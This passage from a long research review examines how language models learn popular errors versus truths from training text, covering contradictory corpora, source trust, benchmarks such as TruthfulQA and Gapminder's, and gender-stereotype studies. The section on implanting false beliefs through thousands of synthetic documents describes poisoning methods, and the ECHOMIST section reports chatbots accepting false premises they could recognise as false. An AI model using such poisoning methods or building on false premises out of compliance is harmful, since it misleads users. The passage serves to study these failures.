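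In the last row, the size of the error depends on the final digit of one of the numbers in the problem, so the model can learn to predict which wrong answer will appear. The correct share fell below 50% and stayed there in models with up to 3.08 billion parameters. But the correct solution still had 65.1% of the probability when compared only with the wrong answer determined by that digit. The low share might therefore mean that the model was less sure of its arithmetic, not that it had adopted the false system.

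These results come from a single-author preprint about artificial maths problems, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models. The preference against random errors is also fragile. On the main corpus, models with fewer than 86 million parameters did not show it, although on the second corpus it appeared from 12 million. A 413-million-parameter model with an older design scored only 51.2%.

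The result for shared errors has more support. Krestnikov also changed names throughout Wikipedia paragraphs by a fixed scheme, so that France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. Models trained on an equal mix of original and altered paragraphs ranked the original higher in only 46% to 49% of pairs.

### When the style of a text counts

Krestnikov's right and wrong solutions look alike, but texts on the web differ in style, and a model might use style as a clue to which text is right. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and gave each two sets of facts that differed in birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer. For each person, five texts presented one set in one style, such as a newspaper's, and five presented the other set in another style, such as a novel's. The researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama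 2 on these texts and compared the probabilities it gave to short, plain statements of each version.

When newspapers and novels contradicted each other, the model favored the newspaper version 63.9% of the time. It also favored scientific reports over novels (61.8%), newspapers over social media (60.7%), and correctly spelled texts over misspelled ones (59.5%). The preference for newspapers over novels varied with the type of fact. It was 80.1% on birth dates but only 55.0% on employers. When the researchers reworded the test statements in the style of a novel, the model still favored the newspaper version 64.8% of the time, so it wasn't just matching the style of the question.

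Li and colleagues suggest that models learn in pretraining which kinds of text tend to agree with the rest of the corpus. To test this, they attributed conflicting biographies of the same people to two groups of made-up newspapers. For some people, they added texts with no named source, most of which backed the first group's version. For the others, the model saw only one text from each group. The model came to prefer the first group's version for these people too, and the preference grew with the size of the majority. When the added texts supported both groups equally, the model had almost no preference.

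With the same method, the preference for newspaper style disappeared when both versions had equal support, and reversed when the novels' version had a nine-to-one majority. So a model could prefer newspapers just because they usually agree with other texts, without having learned anything about fact-checking. Li and colleagues ran all of these experiments by fine-tuning on artificial biographies, so their account of how the preference arises in pretraining remains an inference.

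### Sources with a track record

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) removed even style as a clue. They replaced famous people's names with random codes and wrote definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is a random tag that stands for a source and "xyz" is the code for Cleopatra.

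In the first stage of fine-tuning, a model with 2.8 billion parameters trained on definitions of codes, drawn from two sources, and on separate questions and answers about the same codes. The answers always agreed with definitions that had the reliable tag and never with those that had the unreliable tag. For example, if a definition with the unreliable tag defined a code as Socrates, the answers about that code fitted someone else. In the second stage, the model trained only on definitions of new codes. A third had the reliable tag, a third the unreliable tag, and a third a new tag.

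The researchers then asked questions about the new codes. The model answered better when the definition had carried the reliable tag, even though every definition in the second stage was correct. Its loss on the definitions themselves was practically the same for both tags, so it had learned to predict them equally well but made more use of those with the reliable tag when answering questions.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the differences small but significant. The effect became noticeable only at about 1 billion parameters and was larger in bigger models. It also appeared, more weakly, in a small model trained from scratch on a toy version of the task, so it doesn't depend on what a model has learned about sources from web text.

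The researchers offer a partial explanation. Every training example pushes the network's weights in some direction. After the first stage, the push from a definition with the reliable tag was better aligned with the push from questions about the same person, so learning the definition also improved the answers. They measured this difference before the second stage began, but they don't know what causes it.

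When asked directly for the name behind a code, the model did better on definitions with the previously unseen tag than on those with the reliable one, which doesn't fit a simple explanation based on trust.

In another variant, definitions with the reliable tag were true for 95% of people, and those with the unreliable tag were false for 95%. The model now absorbed the reliable tag's occasional false definitions more than the unreliable tag's occasional true ones, even though the training answers contradicted the false definitions and supported the true ones. The tag's accuracy on other people affected the model more than the training answers about the person in question.

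### Forty thousand documents about a false fact

A model may also be less likely to believe a false claim that contradicts what it has learned about related subjects. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) tested this by trying to implant 24 falsehoods in Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter chat model. For each falsehood, another language model wrote 40,000 documents that treated it as true, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers fine-tuned the chat model on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

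The falsehoods ranged from plausible news events to the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance rather than the square. Another was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. To test how deeply the model had absorbed a claim, the researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also told it that its training had contained something false, and had a second model argue with it over four turns.

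Most of the falsehoods persisted in these tests. Longer reasoning didn't help much either. A separate 32-billion-parameter reasoning model mentioned the common advice of 350°F for cakes but still concluded that 450°F was best.

Training instilled weaker beliefs when the claims contradicted basic knowledge. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as wrong when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Across the 24 falsehoods, the probability that the original model gave to the false answer predicted fairly well how successfully training instilled the belief, explaining around 60% of the variation on most measures.

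This resistance seems to come from the model's other knowledge, but it could also come from repetition. Pretraining text presumably states the inverse-square law directly many thousands of times, so the model could have resisted the false law without comparing it with planetary orbits. Repetition can't fully explain the result, however, since recipes must also give 350°F very often. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

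The falsehood also had unusual advantages, since the false documents came after pretraining and no new text supported the truth. Even so, little text was needed by the standards of pretraining. Models typically came to believe the false claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens, although more documents helped with the least plausible claims.

Slocum and colleagues also tested what made the documents effective. The documents worked much better when they agreed more closely with one another and stated the claim more directly. Attributing them to well-known institutions, invented ones or nobody made no clear difference, and replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect only somewhat.

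A source's reputation may matter mainly when sources disagree, which would explain why this result seems to conflict with the two studies of source and style. In those studies, the model saw two versions of each fact or had learned that one source was wrong, whereas here all the new documents agreed.

Models held false claims from the prompt much less firmly than false claims learned from documents. When Slocum and colleagues used persuasive instructions instead of training, the model applied the false claim in its tasks but often abandoned it in an argument. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) combined the two methods by training a model on documents to adopt whatever facts its prompt listed. This worked better than prompting alone, but the model still gave up the belief when a user pushed back over several turns.

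### Two identical tables

Prompts make it easy to test the effect of a source's reputation separately from that of repetition. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, place or organization. They attributed each table to a source, such as a government agency or a social media user, and measured how much the attributions changed the probabilities of the two answers.

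All 13 models preferred a table with a named source to one without. Across the models, government agencies ranked first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. This matches the preference for formal text that Li and colleagues found in training, although the sources here were invented and so had no record of being right.

The researchers then showed the social media user's table twice and the government agency's table once. Every model now favored the social media user, and the repetition shifted the probabilities by about 30 percentage points on average. The second copy added no evidence, because it came from the same user.

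In two further versions, the shift depended mostly on how often the text appeared, not on how many users it came from. When two different users each had their own copy of the table, the shift was about 34 points, hardly more than with a single user. When both users' names appeared above a single table, the shift was only about 6 points, and the models still preferred the government agency.

Telling the models to ignore repetition and consider credibility helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning one small model and instructing it to consider credibility reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%. Schuster and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions and had the models answer without reasoning first, so an assistant that reasons about its sources might do better.

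These results concern how models read a prompt, and repetition in training may work differently. But if it works similarly, five hundred websites that copy one guess could outweigh an agency's measurement.

### What agreement can and cannot correct

In the training experiments, models tended to believe claims that agreed with other text. They favored a rule that fit thousands of solutions over errors that each fit only one, sources gained influence by agreeing with other texts, and false documents were most effective when they agreed with one another. This favors the truth whenever accurate texts agree and mistakes differ. If sixty websites copy a census figure correctly and forty miscopy it in forty different ways, only the correct figure appears on more than one site.

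The same tendency also favors errors that many texts share. Forum posts claiming that more babies are born at full moon agree with one another as closely as accurate copies of a census figure do. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings might poison a model because the texts supporting them seem consistent.

A source's reputation could in principle help a correct minority. Suppose science columns agree with the rest of the corpus on almost every subject, and parenting forums less often. A model might learn from those other subjects to give the columns more weight, and then do the same for claims about the full moon, where the columns are outnumbered. Two of the results support parts of this mechanism. In the biographies experiment, a preference learned from some people's biographies carried over to other people's. In the experiment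 with tags, a source's general record could override the evidence about a particular person.

But Li and colleagues tested the carried-over preference only with one text on each side, so their trusted newspapers were never outnumbered. In the experiment with tags, the source that prevailed over the evidence was wrong. Krestnikov's experiment with an 80% majority for a false rule shows how strongly the more common claim can influence a model, although his texts had no sources for the model to distinguish.

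Judging sources by how well they agree with other texts can also fail when most writing on a subject is wrong. If most texts about folk remedies repeat the same false claims, a column that corrects them will disagree with the rest of the corpus about many remedies. A model that judges sources separately for each subject could then learn to discount the column on folk remedies, where it is most useful.

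### Records against prose

None of these experiments compares grounded records with prose that contradicts them. Krestnikov's right and wrong solutions are both worked derivations, the conflicting biographies are all prose, and Schuster and colleagues put both sides in tables so that style would not affect the result. Slocum and colleagues wrote documents for only one side.

The experiment with tags comes closest, because the answers that established which source was reliable came from a database of notable people. In that sense, the model learned to favor the source that agreed with a record. But the model was trained on the answers as ordinary text, so their origin had no effect on what it learned. If the answers had been consistently false, the model would presumably have learned to favor whichever source agreed with them.

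The outcome could also be different when records contradict prose. In Krestnikov's corpus, the right and wrong solutions follow the same problem, so giving more probability to one leaves less for the other. A ward's log and a forum post never compete in this way, so the log can weaken the model's belief in the myth only after the model works out what the rows imply about births at full moon and connects that to the words people use on the forum.

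The coin experiment suggests that this step may be the hardest. GPT-3.5 could not say in words whether a coin was biased, even though nothing in its training text contradicted the flips. A direct test would have to train a model on logs that show one pattern and posts that state another, and vary the number of log rows and posts separately.

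## Do models answer correctly where most people are wrong?

The experiments with contradictory texts used invented people, artificial maths problems and implanted falsehoods. Researchers have also asked existing models about popular errors. These tests offer less control, because the models were trained on whatever text their developers collected, but they use errors that people actually make.

### TruthfulQA

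Lin and colleagues built TruthfulQA in 2021 to provoke imitative falsehoods. It has 817 short questions in 38 categories, including health, law and politics. They first wrote questions that they expected some people to answer wrongly and tried them on the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters). They dropped the questions it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used this experience to write another 380 without testing them on the model.

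| | GPT-3 with its best prompt | Human |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | 58% | 94% |
| Answers both true and informative | 21% | 87% |
| False and informative answers | 42% | 6% |

The 94% came from one person, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access and a suggested limit of two minutes each. It therefore shows that the right answers are easy to look up, not that most people know them. GPT-3's 58% is a poor guide to how often it repeated popular errors in general, since more than half the questions had been kept because GPT-3 got them wrong.

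The largest models in each family were generally the least truthful. In the GPT-Neo/J family, a set of open models similar to GPT-3, the largest was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. Part of this decline could arise because a small model can score well by saying something true but useless, as the smallest GPT-3 did about the smashed mirror. But larger models also did worse on the multiple-choice version, which doesn't allow such answers and on which no model did significantly better than random guessing.

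Lin and colleagues also considered whether their filter had selected questions whose odd phrasing confused large models. They changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia or common sense. For example, "What happens if you smash a mirror?" might become "What happens if you smash an egg?" Larger models did better on the edited questions. Rewording the original questions made little difference, and larger GPT-Neo/J models did worse than smaller ones even though the researchers hadn't used them for filtering. These checks make it likely that many of the false answers were imitative, although Lin and colleagues could not rule out subtler weaknesses.

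Other evidence suggests that larger models move closer to what most people think. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) asked 35 models whether they agreed with each of 4,407 statements, such as that an accountant is good at mathematics and logic, and whether most other people would agree. They compared the answers with those of 2,046 people and gave each model a combined score for agreeing with the majority and predicting its opinion. A tenfold increase in model size raised this score by 8.6 percentage points. The models gave the same answer to both questions about 90% of the time. But many of the statements are matters of opinion, so the study can't show that larger models agree with the majority when it is wrong.

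Lin and colleagues later added results for some newer systems, including WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could search the web, and InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained further on human ratings. These did better, but the best still fell well short of the human. On a different set of questions, a study described by Euronews (2025) found that newer chatbots told facts from falsehoods with an average accuracy of about 91%. The decline with model size found in 2021 is therefore a poor guide to current chatbots. But web search and human ratings are additions to pretraining, so these improvements don't show that base models became better at avoiding popular errors. TruthfulQA's questions and reference answers have also been public since 2021, so any model trained since then may have had them in its training data.

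### Statistics that most people get wrong

TruthfulQA covers errors that some people make, while Gapminder, a Swedish foundation that teaches global statistics, looks for errors that most people make. For its 2017 survey, two polling companies put 12 three-option questions to about 12,000 people in 14 rich countries.

Someone guessing at random would get four of the 12 questions right on average, but the public averaged 2.2. Fifteen percent of people got every question wrong, compared with 0.8% expected from guessing. Only 10% got more than four right, compared with 37% expected from guessing. Gapminder left out a thirteenth question, about climate experts' forecasts, because 87% of people answered it correctly. Including it would raise the public's average to about 3.1 out of 13, still below the 4.3 expected from guessing.

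Because the public scores this far below chance on these questions, a model's score can help distinguish ignorance from a popular error. A model with no information about the subject will score about 33%. A model that gives each answer as often as the public does will score about 18%, and one that always gives the public's most common answer will probably do worse. A score clearly above 33% requires some information about the right answers.

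These errors have different causes. Gapminder's *In all low-income countries across the world today, how many girls finish primary school?* reports that between 4% and 11% of people in each country answered correctly. It suggests that people think of places like Afghanistan and South Sudan, where fewer than 20% of girls finish, although only 2% of the world's girls live in such countries. In Rwanda, which has also had a lot of bad press, 94% finish. This resembles the reporting bias in the black sheep example, because readers can get the overall figure wrong even if every news story about Afghan girls is accurate.

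Other errors are outdated facts. Gapminder's *Thirty years ago, 56% of the world's population lived in low-income countries* also discusses a question about life expectancy, which 37% of people answered correctly. Fifty years would have been right in the mid-1950s and early 1960s, and 60 years in the 1970s and 1980s. A corpus that includes old almanacs and reports will contain accurate statements of both figures. Grounded text can therefore lead a model to the popular wrong answer if the model doesn't account for when each text was written.

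### Chatbots on Gapminder's questions

Gapminder has since tested chatbots on questions of this kind. In *Artificial Worldview Benchmark Methodology*, Zheng, Wollsén and Rosling chose 365 questions about poverty, health, the environment and other global issues and wrote 108 wordings of each, which made 39,420 prompts per model. Three language models graded each response as correct, wrong, very wrong or indecisive, and a grade counted if at least two agreed.

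*Analysis of Different LLMs (Large Language Models)*, a student project that used the published dataset, found that every model did better than chance and was right at least about half the time. OpenAI's o3 did best. Newer models didn't always beat older ones. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more accurate than its successor, Claude Sonnet 4. WAB's *Factfulness, Inquiry & Global Ignorance*, a school's teaching page about the benchmark, describes the chatbots of early 2025 as far ahead of people but not free of misconceptions.

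The scoring makes these results look a little better than they are, because it excludes indecisive answers before calculating the share that are correct. A model that gives 40 correct answers, 20 wrong ones and 40 indecisive ones scores 67%, although only 40% of its answers were correct.

The wording of the prompt could also change a model's answer. One question asks what share of the world's waste comes from North America, with the options of around 14%, 28% and 42%. When the prompt asked for a sentence for a museum poster, Gemini 1.5 Pro picked 42%. When it asked for the option the model thought most correct, with three steps explaining the choice, Gemini picked 14%, which is right. Zheng and colleagues set the models to answer with almost no randomness, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Gemini may have picked a striking number to suit a poster, or it may have needed the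 request for steps to work out the answer.

The student project found a similar effect across questions. Prompts that mentioned Wikipedia as a source seemed to do better at some points than prompts that mentioned cleaners, though Gapminder doesn't appear to have tried the Wikipedia wording on every model. If the effect holds up, it fits the idea that models adjust their answers to the kind of text they seem to be writing.

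Still, scores above 50% don't show that the models learned the right answers from mostly false text. Gapminder polled people, whereas the next-token loss depends on what people write. Someone who wrongly believes that few girls in poor countries finish primary school may never write about it. Most of the text on the subject probably comes from aid agencies, journalists and encyclopedia editors, many of whom look up the figure. Most text on a subject can therefore be right even when most people are wrong about it, and a model that matches the text will then answer more accurately than the public. Myths about mirrors and full moons are different, because people repeat them in writing.

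Some official figures have few competing myths in print. Issues & Insights' *Artificial Ignorance* (2026) describes a test in which four chatbots answered a question about the share of US households with children where a child goes hungry on an average day because of poverty. All four correctly chose "less than 1%"; the US Department of Agriculture's figure is 0.19%. This is a single example from an opinion site, taken from a quiz designed to expose political falsehoods, so it is weak evidence of how often chatbots get such questions right.

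### Autism myths

*When Machines Get It Wrong* (Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel, 2026) seems to show the opposite. The study tested GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and 178 people in Spain on 28 statements about autism. Eighteen of the statements were myths, such as that autistic people have no empathy, and the rest were true. The study reports that the models were wrong 44.8% of the time and the people 36.2%.

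The participants were better educated than the Spanish public, with almost 90% holding a university degree, and one in five was close to someone with autism. The models date from May 2025. A bigger problem is that the paper's headline figure for people doesn't match its own data. The paper also lists how many participants agreed with each statement, and these figures average about 22% on the myths and imply an overall error rate of about 24%. Only one myth was believed by more than 36.2% of participants.

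The study also scored people and models differently. It counted people as believing a statement only if they chose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, but recorded each model's response as a percentage of agreement. A person who chose the midpoint for a myth made no error, while a model that half agreed presumably counted as half an error. This could make cautious answers look like belief in myths, and the paper describes Claude as tending to answer conservatively. The paper doesn't report the models' results on individual statements, so readers can't check how much this mattered.

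Even if the numbers were right, the study wouldn't show what models do where most people are wrong, because most of these people were right. Only 37.2% of them believed the most popular myth, that autism makes people react unpredictably. Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel do report that the models did better on myths that scientific writing has widely debunked, such as the claim that screen use causes autism, and worse on myths about feelings and social life. They suggest that people learn about feelings and social life in autism from knowing autistic people, though they didn't compare participants who knew autistic people with those who didn't.

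In an audit reported in *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (Hedrih, 2026), reviewers judged 49.6% of chatbot responses to health questions problematic and 19.6% highly problematic. The questions covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, all fields with a lot of misinformation. These figures don't directly measure imitative falsehoods, because a response can be problematic without repeating a myth.

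### Do models make the same mistakes as students?

If models learn popular errors from text, their wrong answers should resemble people's. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, tested this on 3,202 exam questions in subjects from mathematics to the humanities. Each question had one right and three wrong options, and at least 50 students had answered it. When a model answered wrongly, they checked whether it had chosen the students' most common wrong answer. A random choice among the three wrong options would match it 33% of the time.

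The researchers measured the models' choices in two ways. In one, the model received all the options and picked a letter. In the other, it received only the question, and the researchers calculated the probability it assigned to the text of each answer. The table shows the results for the smallest and largest models, from the Qwen family.

| Model | Wrong answers, picking a letter | Share matching students' commonest error | Wrong answers, scoring the text | Share matching students' commonest error |
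|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 1,781 | 51.6% | 2,116 | 39.0% |
| 72 billion parameters | 435 | 59.3% | 1,323 | 42.6% |

Models from the Llama family gave similar results. Their errors resembled the students', but much less when the researchers scored the text of each answer. That method is closer to measuring what the model would write unprompted, so it better tests whether the model learned the error from prose. When the options are presented side by side, the model may choose the most plausible wrong answer for the same reason a student does, such as missing a step in a calculation, even if the mistake never appeared in its training text.

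The larger model made far fewer errors than the small one, though its errors were slightly more like the students'. When the models answered by picking a letter, the small model chose the students' most common wrong answer about 919 times and the large model about 258 times, a fall of 72%. Other errors fell by 79%. So on school subjects, popular errors fell with model size almost as much as unpopular ones, while on TruthfulQA larger models made more popular errors.

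The difference probably comes from the text. Most of what people write about photosynthesis or long division is right, and the students were right 60.5% of the time on average. Liu and colleagues don't report separate results for the questions that most students got wrong, though their dataset would make this possible. Those results would be the closest comparison with Gapminder's.

### When the right answer is already in print

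A model may answer the questions in these benchmarks correctly simply because it was trained on text that gives the answers. Researchers need to know the right answer to mark another one wrong, and they usually find it in something that people have written. Lin and colleagues attached a source supporting the true answer to every TruthfulQA question, often a Wikipedia page.

Gapminder itself produces debunking text. Its page about girls' schooling presents the question, the right answer, and an explanation of why people get it wrong, in ordinary prose. Gapminder also develops free materials to help teachers correct such misconceptions, and the benchmark's dataset is public. A model could learn that most people underestimate how many girls finish school without seeing a table of completion rates.

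People can also answer a question correctly because they have heard the error corrected. Rosling (2017) describes a follow-up survey in Sweden, in which Gapminder asked people who had answered a question correctly where they had learned the answer. Without prompting, 46% named Gapminder or Rosling, who had campaigned against the error. A survey that recorded only their answers would not have shown where they learned them.

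Debunking text can affect a model even if it is rare, since a model can learn to answer one way in forums and another in science columns. If a user asks in a formal style whether more babies are born at full moon, the model may answer as the science columns do, even if forum posts outnumber them a hundred to one.

Correct answers on famous myths are the weakest evidence for carry-over, because these myths attract the most corrections and the model may have learned the answers from those. Wrong answers are more informative in one respect, since they show that the grounded text and the debunking text together weren't enough to change the answer to that prompt. The best test cases would be errors that nobody had corrected when the corpus was collected.

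### What assistant training adds

Most of the recent results come from chatbots, which are trained further after pretraining. Lin and colleagues recommended training models on examples of truthful answers or on human ratings to improve their scores. Developers now routinely do both, though truth is not always the main aim.

Suppose a base model gives "yes" a 90% probability when someone asks whether births rise at full moon. The developer then trains it on ratings from people who compare pairs of answers and prefer the one that says no, and the model starts answering no. We can't tell from this answer alone whether the model had already learned it from ward logs, had already learned it from a science column, or first learned it from the ratings. In the first two cases, the ratings only made the model more likely to give it.

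Assistant training can also teach a general habit of correcting people. In the study Euronews describes, chatbots were more likely to correct a false statement than to acknowledge that the user might believe it. When a user claimed to believe in dragons, Claude concluded that the user clearly didn't, because the belief was incorrect. Objecting to dragons would not help a base model predict the next post on a fantasy forum. If a chatbot has learned to doubt anything that sounds like folklore, it can reject many myths without knowing much about births, mirrors or the heart.

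But this training doesn't always favor the truth. Gapminder's survey suggests that most raters will prefer a wrong answer about girls' schooling if they judge from memory. Their ratings may then contribute less to a chatbot's correct answer on such a question than to a correct answer about dragons.

A chatbot's answers also depend on the product around the model. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organization, found errors when it tested chatbots on false claims through the companies' developer interfaces. Google replied that the Gemini models in the test were out of date, and that its own website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company tried them later. Such differences may come from a newer model, a web search or hidden instructions, so they don't show what a model learned in pretraining.

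The original TruthfulQA results largely avoid this problem, because GPT-3 and most of the other models in the main test had no assistant training. But the results are five years old, and the models mostly failed.

### A test that avoids both problems

A better test would use base models and control their training corpora. Researchers would choose statistics that most people got wrong in a survey, such as the share of girls who finish primary school. The first model's corpus would include the official tables and popular prose, but no passage that states the right answer in words. A second model would train on the same corpus without the tables. If the first model gave the right answers more probability than the second, the tables must have helped.

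Finding all the debunking text is the hard part. A search for the exact percentage would miss a sentence such as "most girls in poor countries now complete primary school", and a few missed passages could teach the model the answer.

Changing the tables would get around this and apply the counterfactual test to the model itself. Each question has a true answer, a popular wrong answer and a third option that few people choose. For a random half of the questions, the researchers would replace the true figures with ones that support the third option. They would also change related figures so that the tables stayed consistent, and remove other copies of the original figures. If the model moved toward the third option on those questions, it could only have learned this from the altered tables, since neither popular belief nor any leftover debunking text supports it.

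The researchers would read the probabilities of the three answers directly from the base model. They would use several neutral wordings, because a single wording can change the answer as much as the museum poster did. They would also include questions from the same tables that most people get right. If the model followed the altered tables only on those questions, it could use the records in general, but the popular error was interfering on the others. If it followed the tables on neither set, the model would be failing to turn tables into prose.

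The test would need many questions, because with 365 questions and scores between 33% and 40%, a gap of less than about seven points between two models could easily be due to chance. Training large models from scratch on altered corpora is also expensive. It would be cheaper to continue pretraining an open base model on the altered tables, but that model would already have been trained on the original figures and the articles that explain them.

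## When a model repeats a popular error, does it know better?

One wrong answer can't show whether a model never learned the truth or learned it and still repeated the popular error. Researchers therefore ask the model about the same fact in several ways, or look inside the network for signs that it represents the claim as false.

### Questions that take a myth for granted

Someone who asks how far to live from a 5G tower to avoid its radiation has assumed that the radiation is dangerous. *How to Protect Yourself from 5G Radiation?* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2025) collects such questions in a benchmark called ECHOMIST and puts them to 15 models with assistant training. The questions are based on 216 false claims that circulate online. Some of the questions come from real chatbot conversations and social media posts, and GPT-4 wrote the rest.

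The researchers also tested whether the models could recognize the claims as false. They presented each claim directly and asked the model to choose between "this is true", "this is false" and "I don't know". They added a true counterpart for every false claim, so a model couldn't score well by always answering "false".

Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, answered 81.8% of these direct questions correctly. But when a question presupposed the false claim, the model accepted the claim and built on it in 57% of its replies. GPT-4 did so in 37.3% of replies, and OpenAI's o1, the best of the 15 models, in 25.8%.

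Ignorance can't explain all of Llama's errors. Half of the direct questions concerned true claims, so even if Llama got all of those right, it must have recognized at least 63.6% of the false ones. If the questions were spread evenly over the claims, at most 36.4% of its replies involved a claim it misjudged. That leaves about a fifth of all replies in which it accepted a claim it could identify as false.

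Ignorance does explain some of the errors. The three models the researchers checked did worse on claims they were less confident about. When a claim had first appeared in 2025, mostly after the models' training data ended, most models accepted the false premise in more than 70% of replies.

Guo and colleagues attribute the rest of the gap to excessive compliance, since developers train assistants to be helpful and agreeable. Pretraining could also produce this gap. On the web, people who ask how far to live from a tower probably get a distance in reply more often than a correction. "Is this true?" is more typical of a fact-checking page, and the researchers took many of their claims from Snopes, a fact-checking site. A model that imitates the usual reply to each question would repeat the myth when asked for a distance but recognize it when asked whether the claim is true. All 15 models had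 assistant training, so the study can't separate these explanations.

GPT-4 also did better without being given any new facts. Its results improved by 13.4% when the researchers had it first check each question for misinformation and then warned it about any it found. GPT-4 therefore had some of the information it needed but didn't use it by default.

### What people think about jobs, and what the statistics say

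Researchers can compare a model's answers about which jobs men and women do with both popular impressions and official statistics. In *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023) gave four models sentences such as "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late" and asked who was late. Either person could have been, but the models pointed this out only 5% of the time. When asked whether the pronoun could refer to the other person, three of the four models mostly agreed that it could.

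The researchers ranked the jobs by how often the models chose them and compared the ranking with people's ratings of how male or female each job is, and with US labor statistics. They used Kendall's tau, which measures how consistently two rankings put pairs of jobs in the same order. It is 1 if the rankings always agree and 0 if they agree as often as they disagree. For "he", tau was 0.67 with people's ratings and 0.50 with the statistics, so leaving ties aside, the models ordered about 84% of pairs as people do and 75% as the statistics do. For "she", tau was 0.49 and 0.46, a gap that could easily be due to chance with only 30 jobs. The researchers also chose the jobs from the ratings, which may have favored the ratings in the comparison.

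Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, tested ten newer models on a larger set of 106 jobs. They asked each model 75 times per job for the opening of a story about someone with that job, and inferred the main character's gender from the name. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 jobs, and men in only five. Yet for all ten models, ranking the jobs by the share of men gave an order closer to people's ratings than to the statistics. The table shows three of the models alongside the earlier results.

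| Models | Tau with people's ratings | Tau with US statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Four models from 2023, "he" | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Four models from 2023, "she" | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 0.34 |

A ranking ignores the overall level, and when levels are compared the result reverses, with the stories closer to the labor statistics than to people's ratings. The average share of men in the stories was 14 to 29 percentage points below the statistics but 19 to 35 points below the ratings, because people rate these jobs as more male than they are. This may help explain a contrary finding in *Assessing Gender Bias in LLMs* (Bas, 2024). Bas asked five OpenAI models outright whether a worker was male or female, and all five came closer to the statistics than to people's ratings. Bas used a measure that depends on the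 level as well as the order, and the two comparisons also covered different lists of jobs.

Chen and colleagues suspected that assistant training had caused the surplus of women. They pointed to GPT-2 XL, an older model without such training, which wrote about men in 82% of its stories. But GPT-2 XL also differs from newer models in size and training text. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*. They tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 as a base model and again after each of three later stages of training.

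In a preliminary check, the base model already overrepresented women relative to US labor statistics in nearly all of the 84 jobs. In the main test, on 15 jobs, the later stages raised the odds that a character was a woman to 2.31, 2.77 and 3.14 times those of the base model. If a base model wrote about women half the time, odds 3.14 times as high would raise their share to 76%. This model's surplus of women therefore began in pretraining and grew afterwards, although some of the growth could come from the prompts, which the researchers had to word differently for the base model. They compared the results only with labor statistics, so the study doesn't show whether the base model was closer to the statistics or to people's impressions.

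A model that follows people's impressions in these tasks may be predicting text correctly. Novelists who make a carpenter a man are usually following their idea of carpenters rather than employment figures. The loss therefore rewards a model for learning that idea, even if the model has also learned the official figures from a table. Researchers would have to ask the model what percentage of carpenters are women to find out whether it has learned those figures, and none of these four studies did. The wording of the question could also affect the answer, as it did with Gapminder's questions.

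### Truthful and untruthful types of writer

Looking inside the network might reveal knowledge that doesn't appear in a model's answers, but it isn't obvious why pretraining would produce a signal for truth, since nobody labels the documents as true or false. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) suggests that models learn types of writer. Encyclopedias, health agencies and careful newspapers tend to be right about different subjects, but they share features such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. A model that groups them can predict each one better. Given a prompt, the model infers which type of writer is likely to continue it and answers as that type would.

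The researchers tested this on Alpaca, an early chat model, using TruthfulQA's questions about popular misconceptions. A probe used only the activations for the question to predict whether the coming answer would be truthful. It scored about 65% on a scale where 100% is perfect, slightly better than guessing. The model hadn't yet written any of its answer, so the probe was probably detecting something about the question, such as its style or a false assumption in it.

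Then they fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions and tested it on the others. An automated judge rated 74% of its answers truthful, up from 39% before the training. Human graders were stricter but also found a large rise, from 32% to 58%. Training on the same number of ordinary trivia questions didn't help. A model can't learn about climate from the fact that blood type doesn't affect personality, so the training must have changed something more general than which facts the model knows.

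This general change could be a switch to the truthful type of writer, as Joshi and colleagues propose. But the model could also simply have learned to contradict the question, since they note that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA. On a second set of misconceptions, the truthful share rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. When they trained the model on false answers instead, its truthful share on the second set fell to 31%, so the effect of that training did extend beyond TruthfulQA.

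The researchers also trained small models on artificial arithmetic by four writers. Each operator had two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and they picked one at random to count as true. In one version, two of the writers nearly always used the true meanings and the other two nearly always used the false ones. In another, each writer was truthful about different operators, so there was no truthful group. When there was a truthful group, a probe could more easily predict whether the model would give a true answer.

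But nothing in the first version's text marks the truthful pair as right. If the researchers had swapped the labels "true" and "false", the text and the trained network would have been much the same. The experiment shows that a model can learn which writers go together, but that it must learn which group to trust from some other source.

### A truth signal from neighboring sentences

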